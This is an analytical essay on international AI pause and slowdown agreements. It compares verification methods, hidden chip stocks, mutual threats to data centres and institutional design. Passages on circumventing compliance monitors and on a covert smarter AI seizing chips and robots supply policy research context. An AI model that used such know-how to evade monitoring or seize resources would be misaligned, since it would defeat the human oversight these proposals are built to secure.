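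A threat of this kind is credible if each side can carry it out and the other believes that it would. The first condition is easier to meet, because each government's auditors would visit the other's whitesites and know where they are and what is in them. Alexander describes the largest data centres as the size of small cities, with power plants to match, so nobody could move one in a crisis. But both sides would have to keep their data centres vulnerable. If one country buried its data centres or built good missile defences, it could threaten the other's without risking its own. The deal would probably need to limit such defences, as the US and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972.

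It is harder to believe that a government would carry out a threat to attack data centres. In Plan A's scenario for the mid-2030s, only 8% of Americans have paid work, and most people depend on a citizens' dividend whose value is tied to compute. A US president who attacked Chinese data centres would expect retaliation against the ones that support American households. An attack would also be far out of proportion to a modest breach, such as training a model slightly above the ceiling, so a government inclined to cheat could do it a little at a time. The threat is much more believable against a government openly rushing to build superintelligence, because doing nothing might be worse.

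A crisis would also give each side a reason to attack first. The country that destroyed its rival's data centres before losing its own would have a huge advantage, and both governments would know this. Some of the targets might be in smaller states, because Plan A offers them data centres on their territory as a reward for joining. Attacking those would bring more governments into the conflict. The threat would be safer if each side could disable chips without a military strike, for instance through equipment the auditors had already installed, but the security of that equipment would then be critical.

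Even if both sides carried out the threat, they could not restore the world of 2029. If chips last about five years, most of those from 2029 would have worn out by the mid-2030s, and nearly every working AI chip would be in a data centre built or refilled after the deal. To get back to the old level, the parties would have to agree in advance on a protected reserve of about the original size. They would also keep the knowledge gained since the deal. If regulators held algorithmic progress to 1.3 times a year, after ten years one chip of the original kind could do the work that about 14 did at the start, and both countries would still have models at the level of top experts.

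The old balance would also suit the US better than China. Fithian told Nautilus that the whole of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. If the reserves matched each country's original share of chips, a collapse of the deal would return China to a weak position and give the US back its lead. This might make China more eager to preserve the deal, but it might also make it reluctant to sign one on those terms.

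Despite these problems, the threat is worth having if the stock of chips will grow anyway. In Gan's model, a government that discovers a breach restarts its own development. If it could also remove the chips added since the deal began, the follower's catch-up time would return to about the original 12 months.

### Plans with less to destroy

The MIRI agreement has a smaller version of the same problem. Its halt has no end date, so chips could accumulate in monitored facilities for decades. But the restrictions on chip research would keep each chip from getting much better, and if factories held their output steady, the stock would level off at about five years' production as old chips failed. If the agreement failed, developers would also have models much further from superintelligence than under Plan A. Concentrating chips in a few known places makes them easier for other states to shut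 down, but also easier for the host government to take over.

A plan that regulates training but not the supply of chips does nothing about the overhang. Under Miotti's treaty, for example, the stock of chips could keep growing. It could also grow under the simplest option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which would require companies to use all their compute for inference. The project offers this only as a stopgap, though, and over a few months the overhang would be small. Replacing fast cables with slow ones doesn't help much either, since someone could put the fast ones back.

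The hardwired pause is better designed in this respect, because by the end of a ten-year pause most of the old chips would be gone and the new ones would be no use for training. A government that wanted to race would first have to make training chips again. But it would still have its factories, so it might need only a year or two to produce them in quantity.

Inference-only chips could also contribute to a race if an approved model is good enough to do AI research, because copies running on a large stock of chips would do the work of a large research staff. Holliday is right that those AIs could not train a successor on the same hardware, but they could design one, along with the chips to train it on. The overhang would then include ideas that nobody had been able to test. Approving only models that are poor at AI research would reduce this risk, but that gets harder with every year the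 pause is delayed.

Some people who worked on Plan A favour a variant that would hold compute down and let algorithms advance. The overhang would hardly grow, and officials can count chips more easily than they can judge research papers. The drawback is that a covert project would share in the algorithmic progress, as in the example of the hidden 1.5%. Expanding hardware, as Plan A does, protects against a cheater with a small hidden stock, while restricting it protects against an open collapse of the agreement in which both superpowers race with all their resources, so the choice depends on which failure is more likely. The collapse seems the greater danger if inspectors can account for 98.5% of the chips, because any hidden stock would then be small.

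The most far-reaching proposal is to dismantle the supply chain. Its supporters propose destroying many existing chips, the factories, the lithography machines and the equipment used to build those machines, and dispersing the teams that know how to run them. Another version would stop production of extreme and deep ultraviolet machines and gradually shut down the ones in use, perhaps compensating their owners. Either version would create a shortage of chips instead of an overhang, but would make any hidden chips far more valuable.

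### What people could go on using

| Plan | Existing chips | New chips | What people could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Registered and monitored above sixteen H100s | Tracked to monitored sites | Existing models, and new ones below the cap |
| Plan A | Moved to whitesites | Licensed customers only, under tradable allowances | Steadily better models, up to top-expert level |
| Hardwired pause | Registered, then phased out | Inference-only | Approved models, with training at scientific preserves |
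| Compute-limited variant of Plan A | Monitored | Heavily restricted | Better models, but little compute to run them on |
| Dismantled supply chain | Many destroyed, the rest wear out | None at the cutting edge | Existing models for as long as the chips last |

Most users would notice little change at first under the MIRI agreement. They would keep their current chatbots and coding assistants, companies could build new products on them, and nobody would inspect home computers.

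A hardwired pause might make the same services faster and cheaper, but it would leave people fewer models to choose from. Every model would need approval, and if the weights are fixed in the chip, it would also need its own production run. An open model with few users might never get a production run, and as the old chips disappeared, people could run it only if it was small enough for an ordinary computer. Eichengreen and his co-authors warn in Mint that the developers of the approved models could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stop them from exploiting their position.

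Plan A gives people the most, including models far better than today's and a large income from them. It also leaves people dependent on data centres that two governments are prepared to blow up. If Plan A's governments restricted compute instead, models would keep improving, but there would be fewer chips to run them on, so the best models would probably be expensive.

People disagree about how much the public would lose if governments dismantled the chip supply chain. One supporter expects little effect outside the AI industry. A scenario author who imagined the same policy in 2040 described a world that had learned to live without computers. The effect depends largely on which chipmaking machines are shut down, because the factories that make AI chips also make the processors in phones and laptops. Shutting down only the extreme ultraviolet machines would leave people with somewhat older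 computers. Shutting down the deep ultraviolet machines as well would eventually affect cars, medical equipment and almost everything else that contains a modern chip.

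## How compliance would be checked

Verification lets one party check that another is keeping the rules without having to trust it. Nearly every plan for an international agreement needs verification, because the US and China would not trust each other to comply.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking compliance into two tasks. The working paper, from the American research organisation RAND, draws on earlier literature and 18 expert interviews. It has not yet had formal peer review.

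Inspectors have to check that developers use their declared computing power as they say they do. A company might report that 10,000 chips spent a month training a certain model on certain data. Inspectors would confirm that the model came from that run, then test the model, code and data for whatever the rules require. They also have to check for undeclared computing, either during unreported hours at a known data centre or at an unreported site.

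Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. The MIRI agreement would require checking smaller and shorter projects, because a thousand H100s reach its cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. Baker and colleagues also point out that even perfect verification shows only that developers followed the technical rules, not that the rules prevent the danger.

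### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Any one of them, if complete, could be enough to verify compliance, and several together would make up for each other's weaknesses.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they do, for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but rival states could not yet rely on them |
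| Network taps | Devices intercept the data that chips exchange, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | Needs development |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much work the chips did | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately, with protection and rewards | Ready to set up |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Available now |
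| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use |

Security features inside the chips could eventually allow checks with the smallest margin of error. Secure boot, for example, lets a chip start only with approved software, and the chip could then log its activity. But a Chinese inspector would have to trust a chip designed by an American company, which might have built in a way to falsify the log. Owners might also have to replace chips that turned out to be insecure.

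External devices avoid some of these problems, because both governments could examine them before installation and some would work with existing chips. With analog sensors, inspectors would rerun parts of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust, to see whether it gives the reported results. They would then check that the total declared work matches the amount implied by the power readings.

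Suppose that a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% of full speed. They perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the company can account for only 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the unexplained fifth is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the MIRI cap. But a 10% error in the inspectors' estimate would be 10²⁴ FLOP, so a forbidden run could fit within the margin of error every month. With 100,000 chips, a 1% error would be enough to hide one. Such errors matter much less under a high cap. The same 10,000 chips would need eight years to reach Aguirre's 10²⁷ FLOP, even if their owner declared none of the computation.

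Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to estimate the amount of work done from the power used. Rerunning the work can't prove cheating just by turning up a mismatch, because a model can give slightly different results on the same input. Researchers also need ways to recognise declared work designed to deceive inspectors.

The other three layers depend on people. Frontier AI projects employ many people, any of whom might report a violation. It is unclear how well whistleblowing would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Better lie detectors would make interviews more useful, but governments could abuse the detectors. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's permission, though outsiders have trouble checking their claims. These methods would probably reveal more about a project in the US than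 about one in China, where the state can more easily suppress whistleblowers.

### How close the hardware is to ready

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, argues that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One way would be to install purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres and build another data centre, verified by both sides, to analyse confidential information without revealing it. The report presents the prospects as much worse for detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where the obstacles are mainly political.

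Plan A assumes a faster schedule. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. He recently recommended grants to organisations working on it, so he has presumably looked at their progress.

The projects under way are still small. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes its pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot taps the network of a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes their work. This is the developer's own account, and one rack is a tiny part of a frontier data centre. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports growing interest in small demonstrations built from off-the-shelf parts, which could still be close to what a treaty would need. He also describes a possible conflict with security. Data centres may have to encrypt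 their internal traffic to resist a hostile state, but network taps are supposed to read that traffic.

Other researchers are trying to avoid the need for chips that both sides trust. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes controlling the flow of information from the servers doing the work to a separate auditing environment, which determines what gets disclosed. *If you can't trust, then verify*, an introduction to the subject published after *AI 2040*, warns that the system it describes is a proposal and that "many pieces still need extensive work".

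One to two years seems plausible for devices that work when the data centre's owner cooperates, but optimistic for devices that must withstand a government determined to defeat them. Baker and colleagues expect the chip-based and external layers to remain vulnerable to circumvention until substantial progress is made, and they call for pilot programmes and adversarial testing. Such testing takes time because each weakness testers find may require a new design. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely at first on people, intelligence and very simple physical checks.

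### What the plans rely on

PauseAI's nine methods for checking compliance are GPU tracking, chip location tracking, reporting by the chips themselves, energy monitoring, financial intelligence, whistleblowers, and inspections of data centres, developers and chip factories. Most help find large undeclared projects, but only a few could show what a declared data centre was doing.

The nine methods on the list are much better suited to checking PauseAI's ban on training beyond GPT-4 than its suggested rule requiring approval for models with more than a billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training a model that size takes about 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly three days on one H100. None of the methods would reliably detect such a training run unless the chip had a built-in way to report its use.

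The MIRI agreement relies mainly on existing methods. Scher and colleagues propose finding chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, public information, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspicious site at another party's request. The US and China would each be free to run their own checks.

The drafters are confident that the agreement would suffice if governments adopted it soon, which is easier to accept for finding chips than for monitoring their use. After finding the chips, the coalition would have to tell whether they are running existing models or training new ones, and the hardware for doing this is still immature. In the meantime, connecting racks with slow cables could help, and owners could switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. The low cap also leaves room for mistakes, since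 a covert training run several times over it might still fall short of the frontier.

*A Narrow Path* would need more intrusive inspections. Its rules forbid AIs that improve other AIs or can escape the environment they run in, so inspectors would have to examine models and code as well as chips. A perfect chip inventory could show that a developer had enough computing power to build such a system, but not whether it had built one. The licensing system would help with developers who apply for a licence. To find those who don't, governments would need much the same search for undeclared chips as under MIRI's plan.

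Plan A makes the most specific assumptions about new equipment. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo rejects Rodriguez's suggestion that the plan requires verification technology that doesn't yet exist at scale. He says the US and China could send people to every data centre to check by hand that the chips are cold and switched off. He estimates that a crash programme would take 6 to 18 months to get new, monitored data centres working. With enough preparation, governments could instead fit existing data centres with inference-only kits and let them keep serving customers.

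He estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that monitoring would then add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Part of that work is stopping secret communication out of a monitored cluster, and MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that the materials for this would cost less than 1% as much as the cluster. That estimate is very preliminary because it comes from three weeks of research, and neither percentage is based on equipment working at full scale.

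Doing without the monitoring devices would cost far more than installing them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives a price of about $40,000 per H100, so 100,000 chips cost $4 billion. By Kokotajlo's estimate, the devices would add 0.1–1%, or $4 million to $40 million. If the chips last five years, switching them off for 6 to 18 months wastes 10–30% of their working life, worth $400 million to $1.2 billion. The devices would therefore save money even if they cost several times Kokotajlo's estimate, which is a good reason to develop them before a deal is close.

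Monitoring also has drawbacks that aren't included in these estimates. Baker and colleagues warn that it could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power in inspectors' hands. They suggest limiting it to very large projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Kokotajlo describes another safeguard. Chinese auditors would bring a device carrying their own AIs to an American data centre. The AIs would look through all the activity there, report only whether it broke the rules, and then be deleted along with everything they had seen. American auditors would do the same in China. Nobody has built such a system yet. Plan A would make most frontier research public anyway, so it depends on such a system less than other plans might.

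### How many chips could stay hidden

Plan A estimates that investigators could locate about 98.5% of existing chips. It also estimates, with 80% confidence, that a well-run Chinese diversion effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the US unambiguous evidence of a violation. This second estimate assumes that the effort began a year before the deal and that the US carried out its part competently.

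These percentages sound small partly because the total is so large. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so 1.5% would be 3 million, probably more than China's whole current stock. Alexander makes a much stronger claim on Astral Codex Ten by applying the same figure to China alone. He writes that the US could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in monitored sites. If China owned a tenth of the world's chips and hid 0.75% of the world total, it would be hiding 7.5% of its own.

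Recent evidence suggests that finding 98.5% of China's chips would be hard. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. To meet the 98.5% target, investigators could miss only about 30,000. Even if they found every legally acquired chip, they would need to find about 95% of the smuggled ones, and the manufacturers' customer records for those would often be misleading.

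If China's government signed an agreement, it could declare all the chips that evaded American export controls, and American officials would have to judge whether the declaration was complete. Epoch AI has estimated the number of these chips, but its range is 1.3 million chips wide, so the estimate alone could not show that a declaration was short by several hundred thousand. An amnesty for smuggled chips might help, because their owners would have less reason to conceal them.

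Researchers have trouble estimating even China's total compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question unanswered and approaches it both by adding up the chips China could have obtained and by working out how many it would need to train and run its models. Independent estimates like these could reveal a large discrepancy in a declaration, but not an omission of 1.5%.

Satellite images would help mainly with large sites. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends using them alongside other methods. Epoch AI, which maps American data centres from public sources, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some sites are too obscure to appear in the news or in databases, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing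 power. If an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, 15,000 of them need only about 21 megawatts. Half a million would need about 700 megawatts, which is much harder to hide in one place.

Inspectors can probably ignore ordinary computers. Alexander argues that linking hundreds of small chips to match one H100 is uneconomical, because communication delays and limited memory make each chip far less useful than its raw speed suggests.

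### What a covert project could do with them

Suppose that a country has one million H100-equivalents and hides 1.5% of them. At 40% of full speed, those 15,000 chips perform

15,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

They reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI cap, in about two days. Reaching 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, takes them about 2.6 years. The same calculation gives the times for larger hidden stocks:

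| Hidden H100-equivalents | Basis | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 1.5% of one million | 2 days | 2.6 years |
| 30,000 | 1.5% of China's approximate current total | 23 hours | 16 months |
| 500,000 | Covert project in a side branch of *AI 2040* | 83 minutes | 29 days |
| 1.5 million | Median estimate by Plan A's authors, before any detection | 28 minutes | 10 days |

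No realistic chip inventory can stop a determined state from breaking the MIRI cap, because 80 hidden chips would be enough to do it in under a year. Breaking the cap is not very dangerous in itself, however, since many existing models are well above it. The greater concern is how far a covert project could get over the whole length of a halt.

The 15,000 chips would perform just under 10²⁷ FLOP in five years, after which most would probably have worn out. That is about enough for one model on the scale of the 2026 frontier, with little left for experiments. If the coalition tracked all new chips, the project would have trouble replacing its old ones. Better methods would be the greater danger. If methods became three times as efficient each year, they would be 243 times as efficient after five years, compared with less than four times if they improved by a factor of 1.3 each year. MIRI's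 research restrictions therefore matter more than its cap for containing covert projects.

Waiting until 2029 would make hidden chips a much bigger problem. Plan A considers it plausible that hidden stocks by then could train a model on Grok 4's scale in a month or less. A hidden percentage that was tolerable in 2026 might give a covert project several times the computing power that trained today's best models.

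### Why an advancing frontier changes the problem

Under Plan A, the same covert project competes with legal projects that have about 200 times as much computing power. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research, compared with 500,000 in the covert project. One reader asked why the covert project would need more than ten years to do what an unrestricted race could do in about one. The reply was that computing power is a key driver of progress. If the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the covert project is about 14 times slower, so a year of work takes 14 years. This rough calculation leaves out stolen algorithms, which would shorten the time, but the result is close to Plan A's estimate of more than a decade.

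Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that Plan A's governments could adjust the speed of the legal projects to stay ahead of a possible covert one. They couldn't speed up as much as they liked, because the covert project would copy much of the legal projects' progress. Under Plan S, the legal projects stop advancing, so a large enough covert project would eventually pass them. The longer a shutdown lasts, the better governments have to be at finding covert projects.

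Plan A only partly avoids this problem. Its own frontier stops at top-expert level for about five years from the mid-2030s, which gives a covert project time to catch up. The legal projects would still have far more AIs at that level, but one critic argues that a covert project with a smarter AI could use it to seize part of Plan A's enormous stock of chips and robots. There would be much less to seize in a world that had shut down AI.

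Plan A relies partly on detecting covert projects. It expresses high confidence that none would exist by 2040 in its scenario, because of better lie detectors and ways of auditing AI without revealing secrets. Even without these, it says, with less confidence, that governments would very likely discover a project of that size. Neither technology exists in the form the plan needs. If both worked, they would also help verify a long shutdown, which would remove much of Plan A's advantage.

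Kokotajlo makes an argument that applies to every plan. If a small covert project could reach superintelligence in two years, the largest companies could presumably do it in a few months without a deal. Anyone who worries that hidden chips make an agreement useless should therefore worry even more about an unrestricted race. This is a strong argument for having some agreement, but it doesn't show whether to slow development or stop it. If superintelligence needs very little computing power, neither Plan A nor the MIRI agreement could prevent a covert project from building it.

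The evidence from war games is also inconclusive. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 exercises, and Kokotajlo recalls about four that ended with most data centres shut down while the US, China or both secretly continued with smuggled chips. He doesn't know how those games would have turned out, because the players ran out of time. The games do suggest that people playing the American government might cheat as readily as those playing China's.

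The scenario's lead author says that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing it, and that they remain substantially uncertain. They are more worried if a deal begins when AIs are already automating research, because even a small covert project would then have capable AIs to do its work. They think it would be very good to start a year before AIs can fully automate coding, as in the scenario, and even better to start well before that.

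## Who decides, inspects and judges

Somebody has to set the limits, approve training runs and change the rules when the technology changes. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a breach, for example when inspectors report that a fifth of a data centre's computation is unexplained. PauseAI would give most of these powers to an international agency, while MIRI would leave them largely to the United States and China. Under Plan A, each government would regulate its own companies.

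### What the IAEA can and cannot do

PauseAI wants an agency "similar to the IAEA", and MIRI's drafters also borrow from the IAEA. The IAEA's main task is to check that states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Scher and colleagues report that it monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Each country negotiates the details of its inspections with the IAEA. A model agreement that the IAEA's board approved in 1997 also lets inspectors look for undeclared material and interview the people who run a site.

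The IAEA depends on governments for much of what it knows about secret sites. Satellite images and documents from member states helped it investigate undeclared enrichment in Iran, and similar intelligence led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea. North Korea refused, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. The agency cannot force its way into a site. Its board can report a breach to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

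National regulators, not the IAEA, decide who may build a reactor. PauseAI's agency would have to approve every deployment and every training run above a certain size, making it more like a world licensing authority for reactors, which has never existed. The IAEA has also never had to police the superpowers. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the US and China, open only civilian sites of their own choosing, whereas an AI agency would have to spend most of its effort on the US and China. The IAEA's record shows that states will accept cameras and inspectors in sensitive plants for decades, but it is much weaker evidence that either country would let an international official stop one of its projects.

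### One agency or two governments

PauseAI wants every UN member to sign its treaty, and it says a superintelligence would be too powerful for a single company or country to control. But the October 2024 version of its proposal has no voting rule and no procedure for settling disputes. Countries with no AI industry could overrule the US and China if every state had an equal vote, and the great powers could exempt themselves if they had vetoes. The missing rules do the least harm when the agency is approving training runs, because developers need its permission to start and a run doesn't happen if the agency can't decide.

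MIRI has drafted both kinds of institution. Its earlier treaty text would create an International Superintelligence Agency, copied from the body that implements the ban on chemical weapons. A conference of all member states, with one vote each, would set policy and the budget. A council of fifteen would approve inspections and oversee the staff. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and states elected by region would hold the other ten for two-year terms. Most decisions would need a simple majority, and no state would have a veto. Eight council members could therefore send inspectors into an American data centre even if the US and China both objected.

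The later agreement by Scher and colleagues replaces this with an Executive Council that has only two members at first, the US and China. Both must agree to every positive decision, and either can veto the decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates the inspectors and analysts. The two also pay its regular budget. They can choose to admit other states to the council or invite them to its discussions. Other parties can suggest amendments, but an amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees to it. A party outside the council, such as India or France, would therefore take on all the agreement's obligations without a vote on changes to them.

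Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because the US and China lead AI development and because a small council can act faster. It should also make the agreement easier for both countries to sign, since nobody could outvote them. Other powerful states would have less reason to join, and Scher and colleagues concede that these states will join only if it suits their security and economic interests. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a special arrangement. It already accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the US and the IAEA, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

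The two leading countries, the United States and China, would also control training runs above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors from both must be at the site and approve each run in writing, and either country can refuse or demand changes. A Brazilian company training a medium-sized language model would need both signatures. The technical body can ease the rules for activities such as medical AI, but either country could still withhold its signature to hold back a foreign competitor. Brazil could complain to the Executive Council, where the country that refused would have a veto.

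Inspections of suspicious sites look like a more serious weakness. Scher and colleagues took challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. That treaty lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it, but the MIRI agreement requires its whole council to agree. The US or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Once the council has agreed, the host has 24 hours to admit a team that both it and the accuser have approved. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

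Routine monitoring of declared data centres doesn't depend on these votes. The technical body would also give the US and China everything it learned to use in their own checks, and a refusal to admit inspectors would look suspicious. But a hidden project would be most worrying inside one of these two countries, where the council's procedure is least likely to help.

Disputes have the same problem. A state accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then order extra monitoring, make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions. That could work well against a small country, but the US or China can veto a verdict against itself.

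### Tribunals and national institutes

*A Narrow Path* would divide these powers among several bodies. Countries would first create national regulators to license AI development. A treaty would then establish an International AI Safety Commission to oversee development, a joint laboratory called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, and an International AI Tribunal to settle disputes. A separate tribunal would prevent a superpower from judging its own case, but it couldn't make the superpower obey, so its rulings might be most useful for persuading other countries to act together.

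*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, suggests a similar division. A council would make the political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, and an agency would set standards and check that developers met them. The proposal also includes a joint laboratory and a procedure for settling disputes.

Scholefield and colleagues describe several plans in which only a joint laboratory could train models above a certain compute limit, which Miotti and Wasil put at 10²⁴ FLOP. The laboratory's staff would have a strong interest in how regulators judged their work, so a plan with a joint laboratory needs independent judges more than a plan without one.

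The Conditional AI Safety Treaty needs fewer new institutions, because it relies on the AI safety institutes that some governments already have. By early 2025, the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada all had one or something similar. The institutes would decide when to pause development and would oversee audits of developers' models, information security and management. China isn't on the list, and the network could hardly stop a race between the superpowers without a Chinese member.

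It is hard to say what level of risk should trigger a pause. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggests that a developer might have to show a risk of losing control below 0.002% a year (one in 50,000), which it gives as the accepted level for nuclear reactors. If 50 models each just met that limit, and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 0.1% a year, or 1% over a decade. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk partly from the failure rates of its pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable data for an AI system, so the institutes would have to rely on judgement, and two of them could easily disagree about the same model.

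### Plan A and bargaining between governments

Plan A has no global regulator. According to Rodriguez and Cox, each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could verify what the others were doing. Kokotajlo compares this to the alliance between the US and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. The two governments did not fully trust each other, and the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project, but staff on both sides worked together constantly. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials calling one another in much the same way.

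*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls this only half a deal, because the scenario doesn't set out how the two governments would agree on what companies may do with their chips. Its main example is the scenario's 2031 dispute over continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after release. A Chinese company makes progress with the method. Chinese regulators think it's fine, but American regulators want to ban it, because testing a model before release means little if the model can pick up new abilities afterwards. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain and threaten until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the US adopts one too. More generally, the scenario's governments ban whatever most nations consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

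The critic argues that agreements are normally meant to limit this kind of bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure is supposed to do. Neither government would want to give the other power over its economy without knowing how they would settle a disagreement. Bargaining power also has little to do with wisdom. The governments in the story repeatedly make good decisions, but the critic sees nothing in their procedures that makes this likely.

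One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose. The author thought open research and the mutual threat to data centres would significantly improve on the status quo, even if governments had to improvise the rest, and said the team would gladly adopt a better system if somebody proposed one that worked.

The critic answered that the lack of structure would discourage governments from signing. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show both sides that missiles are on their way. Evidence of a dangerous AI project would be more like a verdict from a panel of experts known for disagreeing. Each government might therefore fear that the other would attack its data centres, either by mistake or because the attacker expected to suffer less from the destruction.

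The author is probably right that Plan A would be better than an unrestricted race, but this doesn't answer the point about getting governments to sign. But the critic goes too far in suggesting that any procedure acceptable to one superpower would tend to be unacceptable to the other. MIRI's rule for training treats the two alike, since a run goes ahead only if both approve. Plan A could similarly ban a disputed method until both governments accept it. Either government could then abuse its veto, perhaps by blocking a valuable product until it got a trade concession. In a slowdown, that seems more tolerable than allowing a dangerous method because the governments couldn't agree to ban it.

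| Plan | Sets the rules | Approves or stops training | Inspects | Settles disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Treaty of all UN members | International agency | Several methods, with no inspectorate specified | No body specified |
| *A Narrow Path* | National regulators, then an international commission | Regulators, through licences | Regulators and the commission | International tribunal |
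| MIRI's earlier treaty | Conference of all parties | International agency | Agency, if a majority of the council agrees | Council of fifteen |
| MIRI agreement | US and China | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both agree | Both countries and the technical body | US and China |
| Conditional Treaty | Treaty, with a threshold set by the institutes | AI safety institutes | Auditors, overseen by the institutes | The institutes, on whether a risk is acceptable |
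| Plan A | Governments, by bargaining | National regulators | Auditors from other countries | Governments, by bargaining |

### Lowering a threshold after an advance

If researchers found a method that reached the same capability with a tenth of the training compute, every compute threshold would be ten times too lenient.

Under PauseAI's proposal, the agency could reject any model it expected to exceed GPT-4, but developers of models below the size limit wouldn't have to apply for approval. Closing that gap would require lowering the limit, and the proposal has no procedure for doing so. If the limit were part of the treaty, every UN member might have to accept an amendment, which could take years.

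Under the MIRI agreement, the technical body can test models trained within the limits to see whether the thresholds need to change. After the discovery, events might unfold like this:

1. The Director-General, who heads the technical body, decides that waiting would pose a security risk and lowers the thresholds at once. The ban moves from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, monitoring starts at 10²¹ instead of 10²², and the largest exempt cluster shrinks from sixteen H100s to one.
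2. The new limits last for thirty days.
3. If the US and China both approve, the new limits stay in force. If either objects, the old ones return.

A veto would do little to weaken control of larger runs. Above 10²² FLOP, developers can use only methods on an approved list, so they couldn't use the new one unless the technical body added it. Either country's inspectors could also refuse to approve the run. The gap would be in the smaller runs that nobody monitors. With the new method, a run of 10²² FLOP would achieve what used to take 10²³, which is still below the level that MIRI considers dangerous. A hundredfold advance would bring it up to that level.

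Thirty days is also too short for the rule on clusters. Governments have 120 days from the start of the agreement to find and register their clusters of more than sixteen H100s. Finding much smaller ones would presumably take longer, so an emergency order would expire before anyone could carry it out, unless the council had already confirmed it. MIRI's earlier treaty has a better procedure. Its council would seek consensus for up to 24 hours and then decide by a majority of the members present and voting. The new limits could stay in force even if one superpower objected, though that superpower might then leave the treaty.

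Plan A's capability ceiling wouldn't need to move, though companies would reach it sooner. Because research would be open, people everywhere would notice the method quickly, and covert projects could copy it while regulators argued over a ban. The two presidents might have to settle the matter, as they do in the story about continual learning. People would probably find the problem faster under Plan A than under the other plans, but nobody can say how long the response would take.

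A compute threshold weakens as training becomes more efficient, so it also matters how often officials review it. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti's treaty has states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, the threshold will be six times weaker by the next annual meeting. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. At the same rate of progress, a threshold would then weaken by only about 35% between reviews. No assembly of nearly 200 states could keep to that schedule, so frequent reviews would mean giving the power to a small council or an official.

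### Keeping the institutions in check

An official who can change the law overnight is useful in an emergency, but that kind of power is also what many people dislike about these plans. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, the interviewer told Miotti that some people would rather accept the risk of superintelligence than let international institutions control what everyone on earth can do. Miotti replied that people already can't build a nuclear bomb in their backyard and that this has nothing to do with totalitarianism, though he conceded that there are trade-offs.

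His comparison is convincing for a ban on building superintelligence, which very few people could attempt. It is less reassuring about monitoring, because the data centres that AI inspectors would watch carry ordinary people's conversations, which nuclear inspectors have no reason to look at.

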